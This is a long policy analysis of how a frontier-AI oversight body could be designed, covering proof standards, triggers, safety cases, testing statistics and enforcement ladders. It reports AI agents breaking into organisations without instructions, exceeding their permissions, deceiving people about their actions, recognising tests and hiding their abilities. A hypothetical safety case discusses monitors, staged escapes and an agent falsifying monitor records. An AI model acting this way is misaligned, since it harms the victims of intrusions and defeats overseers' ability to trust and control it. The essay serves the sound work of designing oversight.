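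OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As far as is publicly known, it had not launched by early December.

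The reported plan covers standards for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, and qualifications for auditors. The authority might also turn developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific requirements. The working group had not settled whether the authority would test models itself, how it would divide that work with CAISI, or how membership would work. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to join the first round of assessments. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

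Those gaps matter more than the resemblance to FINRA. A brokerage that leaves FINRA loses most of its business, while a developer that leaves a voluntary authority loses some prestige. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to voluntary schemes in general, telling reporters that without penalties "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". FINRA also has thousands of members, so losing any one of them would not leave it short of money. If three companies paid equal shares of the new authority's budget, each could remove a third of it by leaving.

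The authority could still be useful. Common tests and incident reports would save any later regulator years of work, and the regulator could call on accredited auditors. But under the reported terms, the authority would leave the decision to each developer's chief executive.

### Competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different use of private expertise in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their plan, the government sets required outcomes, such as a maximum level of some risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every developer must buy supervision from a licensed regulator. Competition gives the regulators a reason to invent better and cheaper methods than a government could write into law. Amodei's essay allows for this arrangement as an alternative to testing by an agency.

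Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could seek certification from a private body authorised by the government and, in return, gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. But a developer that expects to fail certification can stay out and accept the risk of being sued. California's laws on verifiers and auditors draw on related ideas.

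If verifiers compete for business, developers may choose the most lenient one. Europe has long relied on private certifiers for medical devices, and manufacturers choose and pay them. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality controls. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, so staff hid the evidence. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. European rules now require unannounced inspections.

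An experiment in India suggests that the problem lies largely in who chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat. Normally, each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

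An oversight body could copy all of this by assigning verifiers to developers and collecting the fees itself. Repeat measurements would help less than they do with chimneys, where a second inspector can put a probe in the same place, because two competent teams can disagree about what a model is able to do. Even an honest verifier only establishes facts. If verifiers also decide whether a model may be released, the government still needs someone who can overrule a bad decision, for the same constitutional reasons that constrain FINRA.

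### National security officials

Intelligence agencies already have secure buildings and classified knowledge of hostile states' aims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A new civilian agency would need years to build comparable defences. The NSA's director already decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers, so giving him the power to halt them would be a small change.

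The NSA would have a conflict of interest, because it also wants to use the capabilities that make models dangerous. It reportedly knew about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and used it for espionage. It told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited the flaw. Criminals and hostile states then obtained the tool, and attackers used it in 2017 for WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. If such an agency kept a model from the public, outsiders couldn't tell whether it did so because the model was dangerous or because the agency wanted to use it, since the reasons would be secret.

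Security officials may also have little interest in harms that don't involve a foreign enemy. The Council on Foreign Relations essay predicts that the public will distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. It also warns against excluding the agencies, because an adversary might then discover a dangerous capability before the United States does. It makes sense to let the agencies supply classified evidence and run some of the tests, but someone else should make the decision.

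### Where the experts come from

Every design needs people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for developers or used to. The list of names reported for the Standards Authority shows how small the field is, though some of the people on it had not been formally approached. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR and previously worked at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who also once worked at OpenAI, sits on the board of its nonprofit and advises CAISI. Both are respected for their work on AI risk, and a body that excluded everyone with such a background would have trouble understanding what developers told it.

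Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. An official's next job can contribute to it as much as their past jobs, which usually get more attention. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other potential employers. The study can't show each examiner's motives, but it suggests that a waiting period after leaving an oversight body is at least as important as one before joining.

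Recruits who own shares in AI developers have another conflict of interest. Federal officials generally may not decide matters that affect their own investments, and the law lets those who must sell defer the tax. That works well for shares in public companies. Selling is harder for employees of private developers whose shares have few buyers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in July. A charter could let recruits place such shares with a trustee who must sell them by a fixed date, and bar the recruits from working on their former employer's cases until then.

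Musk suggested that competing developers test one another's models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals have the skill to do this and a motive to find faults. But they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults, or to be lenient because their own models will be tested in turn. Engineers on loan from several developers could help design the tests, provided none of them signs off on the results.

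Industry funding is easier to manage than industry control. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration fees to review their products, but they do not choose the reviewers. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the companies negotiate with the agency over what it will promise in return. The Council on Foreign Relations essay proposes a stricter rule, under which developers could pay for shared testing equipment but no industry money would go to the people who define what "safe" means. This seems right for setting standards, though a compulsory fee is probably enough of a safeguard for the rest of the budget.

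### The charge of "moat digging"

In September Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that leading developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". He was concerned that cooperation among the leaders would protect them from competitors. Some people in the industry have the same worry about the Standards Authority, which could set entry conditions that developers of open models had no part in writing.

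The proposals do try to answer this. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, and Amodei's tests would apply only above a computing threshold. A later essay in Lawfare argues that careful governance rules and a strong supervising agency can prevent an industry body from being captured. The leading companies would also be the first to face the rules, and Anthropic had already seen how costly a government halt could be. Support has also come from outside the established leaders, with Musk calling Hassabis's plan a good starting point.

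The exemptions protect small companies that are not yet competing with the leaders. A challenger loses its exemption just as it reaches the frontier, and compliance can then be a serious expense for it, even if the leaders hardly notice theirs. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $500 million. The body can reduce this gap by charging fees in proportion to revenue and running the expensive tests itself.

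The rules may still be necessary, because a company can want a rule for selfish reasons and be right about the danger. Firms that oppose regulation have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to developers, who would buy fewer if they slowed down. Whichever design a government chooses, the charge of self-interest is a good reason not to let developers set the threshold or vote on a competitor's model.

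### Who should sign

In the United States, an order to halt a model against its developer's wishes must be made under the authority of someone the President can dismiss, or be open to review by such a person before the order does serious harm. A single administrator is therefore the best choice, because a commission can no longer offer much more independence and makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Verifiers and a self-regulatory organisation can do most of the technical work, but neither can lawfully make the final decision. Other countries have more freedom, and the case for a commission is stronger in those that can protect commissioners from dismissal.

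People other than the administrator should also see the evidence. A separate technical panel with no power to issue orders could publish its findings before she decides, and its members might be able to keep protected terms under the exception in *Slaughter*. She would then have to sign a decision, even if it was to let the model run, which would put her on record if she ignored a warning.

Congress could also require the President to explain dismissing the administrator, but experience suggests this is weak protection. The law requires a president to give 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside a government department. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. It would be more useful for the law to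 keep a halt in force after the administrator leaves, until it expires or her successor signs a written decision to lift it.

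## What evidence should a decision require?

An administrator who can halt a frontier model needs three rules. The first sets the trigger, a condition published in advance that opens a review or permits an order. The second assigns the burden of proof to one party, which must supply the evidence and loses if that evidence falls short. The third sets the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before the administrator may act.

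Suppose a tester reports that a jailbreak makes a model write working attack code, and after a day of tests nobody can say how widely the technique works. The report may be a trigger, but what happens next depends on who has the burden of proof. The model stays available if the administrator has it and is switched off if the developer does. The standard of proof determines how much doubt can remain when the side with the burden wins. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not specify a trigger, a burden or a standard.

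### What should open a review

A review is far less disruptive than a halt, so fairly weak evidence can justify a review. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes developers' policies that already set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are too weak. These policies typically schedule tests during training and both before and after deployment.

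A developer's list tends to leave out dangers that are hard to measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It places several capabilities that did not meet these criteria in a research category without thresholds, including undermining safeguards, acting autonomously over long periods, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The agents that attacked Hugging Face arguably showed the first two.

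A charter can cover part of this gap with triggers based on events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has begun to use event triggers internally. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule puts the burden on whoever wants to continue, and it stops the process even if nobody reads the alert. It would not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff read the alert and advised that the run could go on.

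OpenAI has since suggested a more general trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, because the company calculated them with internal code. A developer could dispute such a trigger for months, whereas an unauthorised connection to the internet is a simple question of fact.

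Precise rules suit triggers better than they suit most of a charter, because a developer needs to know in advance what would trigger a halt to have a chance of avoiding it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in general starting with broad principles, because detailed rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They think regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to prescribe them. But they accept that some requirements can be rules from the start.

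### Approving a drug and stopping a trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies different rules of evidence before and after a drug goes on sale. To get approval, a company must show that its drug is safe for the proposed use and supply "substantial evidence" that it works, which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA has usually expected two convincing trials, though it may accept one with confirmatory evidence. The company's application starts the review, and the company bears the burden of proof throughout, so if the trials leave serious doubt, the FDA refuses approval without having to prove that the drug is dangerous.

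Before testing a new drug on people, the company sends the FDA its plans and the evidence it already has. It may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. The regulations list the permitted grounds:

- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants
- unqualified investigators, or misleading information in the brochure they work from
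- too little information for the FDA to assess the risk
- in later trials, a design that clearly cannot meet the trial's objectives

An FDA official can impose a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to lift the hold or give reasons for keeping it.

The ground about missing information would be especially useful for AI. An official who relies on it only has to show that the file lacks the information she needs to judge the danger, and both sides can check that by reading the file. Officials could abuse this ground by asking endless questions, which is why the written reasons and the deadline for a reply matter. Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days, which is shorter than many clinical holds, but a drug company under a hold can at least find out what the agency wants.

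Removing a drug from sale is much slower, because the FDA must normally offer a hearing first. In October 2000 it proposed withdrawing approval of Baytril, an antibiotic that farmers gave to poultry, because its use was producing resistant bacteria that could infect people. The agency had to produce evidence raising serious questions about the drug's safety, and Bayer, the manufacturer, then had to show that it was safe. Bayer lost, but poultry farmers could use Baytril until September 2005, nearly five years after the proposal. If withdrawing a frontier model took that long, the model would be obsolete years before the process ended.

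The FDA can act faster at the border. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* explains that the agency can refuse imports that merely appear to break the law, for example because the factory failed an inspection. Officers detain the goods automatically, and the owner then has to show that the goods comply. An AI oversight body could adapt this arrangement for models already in service. The body would have to prove only a limited fact, and the developer would then have to prove that the model could safely stay in service.

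| | Approval before release | Halt after release |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The developer asks to release a model | A listed event, such as a jailbreak that unlocks a listed capability |
| **Burden of proof** | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | The body shows that the event occurred; the developer then shows that it can continue safely |
| **Standard of proof** | High, because few people depend on the model yet | Lower for a short halt, higher for a long one |
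| **If the evidence is unclear** | The model waits | The model keeps running unless the body has proved the event |

The body has more to prove after release because customers have come to rely on the model, and withdrawing it hurts them. But the developer still has most of the evidence, so leaving the whole burden of proof with the body would reward a developer for keeping poor records.

### Can approval work for AI?

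In a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of FDA drug regulation, defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a veto. The company must test its product before selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. Carpenter argues that the main costs come from the experiments rather than the decision. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would want, so the veto leads the company to run tests it would otherwise skip.

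This only works if the regulator knows what the product is. A drug is the same molecule in the laboratory and the pharmacy, but customers can cheaply fine-tune an AI model into thousands of variants. Carpenter warns that if every variant needs approval, inspectors will have too many to examine and will miss dangerous ones. If only the original needs approval, a dangerous variant may escape scrutiny. An oversight body could approve a model together with its safeguards, tools and permitted uses, and require a new decision when any of these changes substantially, though someone would still have to judge which changes are substantial.

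The regulator also has to be able to estimate how often harms will occur. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, and after decades of research they can estimate how often a drug will cause it, but nobody can do the same for a model's role in a catastrophe that has never happened. Carpenter suggests that experts write detailed scenarios of possible harms before trying to assign probabilities to them, much as military academies run war games. He calls this "speculative pathology", and it is meant partly to counter the assumption that the worst past disaster is the worst possible one.

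Since the incidents of 2026, an oversight body can use the rate of unauthorised break-ins per thousand training runs as evidence, much as the FDA counts cases of liver damage. A New York Times investigation, carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, describes about a dozen cases in which OpenAI's systems broke into organisations, tried to, or otherwise misbehaved without instructions. The rate would be little help in assessing the risk from biological weapons, and it would depend on developers looking for incidents and reporting them.

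Carpenter also worries that outsiders may not know a model exists. A drug company must register its trials, and hospitals and doctors take part in them, while a developer can train and test a model in private. He thought regulators might detect large training runs by their use of computing power and energy, and that oversight would be easier if only a few companies could afford them, which has been the case so far. But knowing that OpenAI was training a model in June would not have revealed what its agents were doing, so the oversight body also needs either a requirement that developers report to it or people inside the companies.

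Drug companies have a poor record of producing evidence they promise to supply after approval. Carpenter cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. If an AI body approves a model on condition that more tests follow, the approval should lapse on a fixed date unless the results have arrived.

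The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, focuses on the point at which a company would need approval. The FDA is powerful because a company can't market a drug to doctors without its approval. AI has no equivalent single point where approval is required. A company may sell a model through a cloud service, build it into other products or use it only internally, and the existing checks on these routes are patchy. A charter could require approval at the five decisions listed earlier, but the law would need to define each one.

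AI Now's legal warnings are specific to the United States. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress wrote only that frontier models must be "safe", a judge could decide what that meant, so AI Now advises Congress to expressly give the agency the power to interpret such terms. Developers might also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers their choices about what a model will answer. That argument would be stronger against a rule on the opinions a model can express than against a rule on whether it can help with break-ins.

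### Safety cases

Developers cannot test for catastrophe with anything like a clinical trial, so they need another way to meet their burden of proof. Many proposals rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to other safety-critical industries and stress that the argument applies to a given context, so each use of a model needs its own case. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic wrote that a full case could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

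Here is a hypothetical outline of an argument for a narrow claim, that a training run can continue for two more weeks without an agent breaking into anyone else's computers.

| Argument | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No route leads from the test environment to the internet | An outside team attacked the environment for a week and found no way out | Any unauthorised outgoing connection |
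| A monitor would detect an agent that found a route | The monitor caught all 300 staged escapes | One missed escape, staged or real |
| Staff would stop the run before the agent did damage | In 20 surprise drills, staff stopped the run within two minutes | A slow drill, or a real breach after which the run continued |

A reviewer has to examine each row and also check whether the protections could fail together. If each of the three protections fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand. But if an agent that can falsify the monitor's records also deceives the staff, the second and third protections fail together, and the chance that all three fail rises to one in a hundred.

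The right-hand column can also serve as a list of triggers. Under this safety case, OpenAI's staff would have had to stop the evaluation of 27 June, whatever they thought of the danger.

Safety cases can fail badly, so each one needs a reader who is trying to find its flaws and whose career doesn't depend on its success. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for that type of aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and that the people preparing it had already assumed the Nimrod was safe. They had left more than 40 per cent of the identified hazards open.

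OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that, for OpenAI and other developers, structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for nuclear power.

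According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that developers would keep records that agents cannot alter, and attack their own test environments with partly trained versions of the model. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release.

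This would be a large improvement on what happened on 27 June, when the run continued by default. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was, but wasn't sure it would be enough. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and from internal use to release.

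The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, but the published guidelines don't settle how strong their case must be. In August, OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until it could "establish more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). That standard was also unclear, since nobody outside the company could tell how much more evidence would be enough.

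OpenAI has accepted that a developer should have to prove its case, but has not accepted that an outside body should judge it. Every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company wants international standards to include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". But under OpenAI's plan, these standards would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

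### How probable must the harm be?

The earlier threshold formula was based on the assumptions that stopping a dangerous model prevents all the harm and that stopping causes a loss only if the model is safe. A more realistic version drops both. Let *S* be the loss from stopping the model, *H* the harm, *p* the probability that the harm occurs if the model continues, and *r* the share of the harm that stopping prevents.

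If the model continues, the average loss is *p* × *H*. If the body stops it, the public pays *S* and still faces the harm that the stop does not avert, so the average loss is *S* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*. Stopping is better when *S* is less than *p* × *r* × *H*, that is, when

*p* > *S* / (*r* × *H*).

If a stop costs $1 billion and would avert half of a $200 billion harm (*H*), the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 200), or 1 per cent. The figure for *H* is at the low end of what OpenAI counts as severe harm. The other two numbers are invented for illustration.

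The threshold depends heavily on the cost of the halt and the share of the harm it averts. A brief halt that costs $50 million and averts the same share as the $1 billion stop is justified at 0.05 per cent. If rivals' models would cause most of the harm anyway, and the $1 billion stop averts only a tenth of it, the threshold is 5 per cent. A very short halt may avert little harm by itself but still be worthwhile if it gives testers time to learn whether a longer one is needed.

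The formula is easy to abuse. Carpenter warns against rules that assign an infinite or enormous loss to one imagined event. If *H* is the end of humanity and has no upper limit, the threshold falls to zero, and the body must stop every model that anyone can imagine causing it. A developer can likewise inflate *S* by counting every disease that its next model might cure. The body should publish the values it uses for each kind of harm, the scenario behind each value, and a realistic account of how people would respond, so that critics can challenge the numbers before a crisis.

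A threshold of 1 per cent is far below the familiar legal standards of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not, a probability above 50 per cent. An administrator who had to prove to that standard that a model would cause a disaster could almost never act in time. But a law that let her act whenever she believed the risk exceeded 1 per cent would give her almost complete discretion, because no judge could check that belief.

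A better approach is to require strong proof of a limited fact. The legislature, or the body in a public rule, decides in advance which events make the risk high enough for a short halt. The administrator then has to show that such an event more likely than not occurred. For example, she might have to prove that a jailbreak unlocked a listed capability, but not that anyone would use it to attack a power grid. The legislature or the body still has to make a disputed judgement about risk, but it does so in public, before it knows which company the judgement will hurt.

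### What a test can settle

Suppose testers give a model the same escape task ten times and it succeeds three times. The observed rate is 30 per cent, but ten runs are few, and the true rate could be quite different. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. For an observed rate *q* in *n* runs, its 95 per cent version runs from the lower to the upper value of

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

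With *q* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 per cent. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to about 22 to 40 per cent. Both ranges include 25 per cent, so a rule that permitted a halt when the success rate passed that level could not be applied with any confidence to either set of runs.

When no run succeeds, showing that the true success rate is low takes an even larger sample. Zero successes in ten runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per cent. It takes roughly 300 runs without a success to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, which is why the monitor in the skeleton faced 300 staged escapes. All these figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble the situation that matters, so even a thousand runs of one task show very little about a different task.

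The success rate is also not the *p* in the threshold formula. To estimate *p* from it, someone has to judge how often a model would face the opportunity in real use, whether it or a user would take it, and whether the safeguards would fail. A test can still change the estimate of *p*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts put the probability of disaster at 0.5 per cent before a test. The test detects 80 per cent of the models that would cause one and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If it flags this model, the probability rises to about 3.9 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent threshold even though the model is still very probably safe.

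If the same test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent, provided the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. If dangerous models can recognise the test and hide their abilities, so that it detects only 20 per cent of them, a clean result lowers the probability only from 0.5 to 0.44 per cent, and the developer learns almost nothing from the evaluation.

OpenAI's September guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, would have developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set the rates at which a run would be blocked. An oversight body should ask for this rate alongside every test score. When the rate is high, a clean result should count as missing evidence, and the developer has not met its burden of proof. A bad result is still informative, because a model that breaks out of a test environment has shown that it is able to do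 so, whether or not it recognised the test.

Scores also depend on the software that manages the model's memory and tools. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports two results for the model on unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Both results can be correct, but if a safety threshold had been 80 per cent, the choice of software would have decided whether the model's score was above it. For dangerous capabilities, the charter should require tests to use the strongest set-up that a capable attacker could reasonably build, because attackers won't limit themselves to the standard one.

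Even the best independent testers are running out of hard enough tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. If a charter set a threshold at, say, 40 hours, the oversight body would have no dependable way to tell whether a model had crossed it.

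Comparisons between models are often more useful than absolute scores, because some errors affect both models equally. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal (quoted by thezvi) that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to exceed its permissions. OpenAI could see that deception had increased without knowing the exact rate. If the newer model was also better at recognising tests, its true behaviour was probably worse than the comparison suggested.

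### Tips and secret evidence

The first warning often comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. Carpenter expects AI developers to monitor one another more and more, as drug companies already monitor their competitors' products. A developer gains customers if a rival's model is taken off the market. A source may also have mixed interests, as Amazon did when it reported the Fable 5 jailbreak. A tip from an interested source can still be true, so the body should record the source's interests and test the claim.

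Employees may be better placed than rivals to provide evidence. According to the New York Times investigation, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to warn that new models were not being monitored properly during tests. The employees said the executives added no security measures and replied that the tests had to move quickly. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. An oversight body can open a review based on a warning like this without judging who is right, because an inspector can ask to see the monitoring.

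A tip alone should not justify even a short halt. Before ordering one, the administrator should have someone independent of the source reproduce the finding on the model. That person should also run the same test on models already available, since a halt prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If access is arranged in advance, testers could often do both within a day.

During an attack, there may be no time to reproduce anything, so two records from separate origins should be enough. The stolen credentials that linked OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack met this test because each company had kept its own records. Three reports that all repeat one researcher's post count as one piece of evidence.

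Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying mainly on an informant code-named Curveball. German intelligence was handling him, and American analysts could not question him directly. He later admitted that he had made the story up. Because his account was secret, people who might have exposed him could not examine it.

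Some evidence about AI has to stay secret for a while, such as a jailbreak that still works or a report from a spy. The administrator should see all of it, and at least one technical expert from outside the agency that collected it should check it before she acts. The developer needs to know enough to look for the fault, even if it learns the rest only on appeal or not at all. If the developer refuses to let testers reproduce a specific and serious claim, the refusal should be grounds for a short halt, because otherwise a developer with a dangerous model would benefit from keeping testers out.

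## What should the body be able to order, and for how long?

An administrator with enough evidence to act still has to choose what to order. If a jailbreak lets strangers use a model to attack software, she could require a better filter, restrict the model to people whose identity the developer has checked, or take it away from everyone. The table lists eight measures, roughly from mildest to strongest. The last four involve a halt order, which is a binding instruction to stop training, releasing or operating a model.

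| Measure | Risk it reduces | Cost to users | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Dangers the body doesn't know about | Almost none | No, if secrets leak |
| Require tests | Unknown capabilities, weak safeguards | Some delay | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Attach conditions, such as filters or monitoring | A specific kind of misuse or accident | More refused requests, less privacy | Yes, within hours or days |
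| Limit access to vetted users | Misuse by strangers | Everyone else loses the model | Yes |
| Suspend release | Harm from use outside the company | They keep the old model and wait for the new one | Yes |
| Pause training | Accidents during training, and capabilities the model has not yet gained | None at first, later models arrive late | Mostly, since training can resume from a saved copy |
| Withdraw a model | Continuing harm from a model in service | Products built on it stop working | Partly, since some customers will have left |
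| Revoke a licence | Harm from a developer that nobody can trust with any frontier model | They lose all of that developer's frontier models | With difficulty, once staff and customers have gone |

The order is only rough. Pausing training costs users less than limiting access does, though it may cost the developer far more.

Of the measures available, limiting access has the least developed rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing capability and computing thresholds govern what developers must do, but leave largely open who may obtain a dangerous capability from those developers. A developer that does the vetting can favour its business partners, while giving the job to the body means officials decide which companies get the best tools. It would be reasonable for the body to publish the criteria and for the developer to apply them, giving written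 reasons to anyone it turns away.

A regulator can revoke a licence only if developers need one. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes treating permission to operate as a continuing state, which a regulator can suspend or revoke on four grounds: a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, or a new policy threshold. The last ground is riskier than the others, because a regulator could use it against a model that hasn't changed. Unless the danger is immediate, the regulator should give the developer time to meet the new threshold.

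Fines are useful for getting developers to obey the other orders. The table omits them because a fine does not make a model safer.

### Why the body needs so many steps

The theory behind such ladders is named after Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator begins with persuasion and turns to harsher measures when milder ones fail. The measures are usually drawn as a pyramid because most cases should end early. Persuasion is at the wide base, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and, at the tip, revocation.

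The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in a 1989 lecture, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, but some do so only when it pays. Persuasion alone lets the second group cheat, he said, while constant punishment antagonises the first and wastes money, since a highly punitive mining inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines". He also thought regulators must rely on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in frontier AI.

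The theory depends on companies believing that the regulator will go further if it has to. Braithwaite observed that an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air can rarely use it, because the penalty is too drastic for ordinary offences, and the stations know that.

Suppose a developer would save $20 million by ignoring an order to improve its monitoring. Losing its licence would cost it $10 billion, but it puts the chance of that at one in a thousand, so its expected loss is $10 million and it ignores the order. If it instead thinks there is a 50% chance of a $100 million fine, its expected loss is $50 million and it complies. The power to revoke the licence still matters, because a developer that refuses to pay the fine could then lose its licence.

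Braithwaite suggested that the harshest available penalty makes persuasion work better even if nobody uses it. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, he and his colleagues had found a group that had enormous powers, such as the power to stop production on oil rigs, but almost never used them. He called these agencies "Benign Big Guns", but admitted that his data could not show whether they achieved their goals. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects his suggestion as a general theory. Its evidence is that peaceful resistance to governments succeeds about twice as often as armed struggle, which is a very different setting from licensing companies.

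In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's presumption is that a regulator should try the lower steps "until they fail". For AI, the theory needs one change, which is to let the administrator skip steps when the failure of a milder one would be irreversible. If the body sends a developer a warning letter before forbidding it to publish a model's weights, the developer may publish them anyway, and the weights may be on thousands of computers by the time the body acts again.

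### Credit Suisse and its supervisor

An agency may never use its strongest power because it is so respected that it doesn't need to, or because it is afraid to. Fear is a plausible explanation in the collapse of the bank Credit Suisse. In March 2023, clients were withdrawing money so fast that the bank faced insolvency, and the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS over a weekend.

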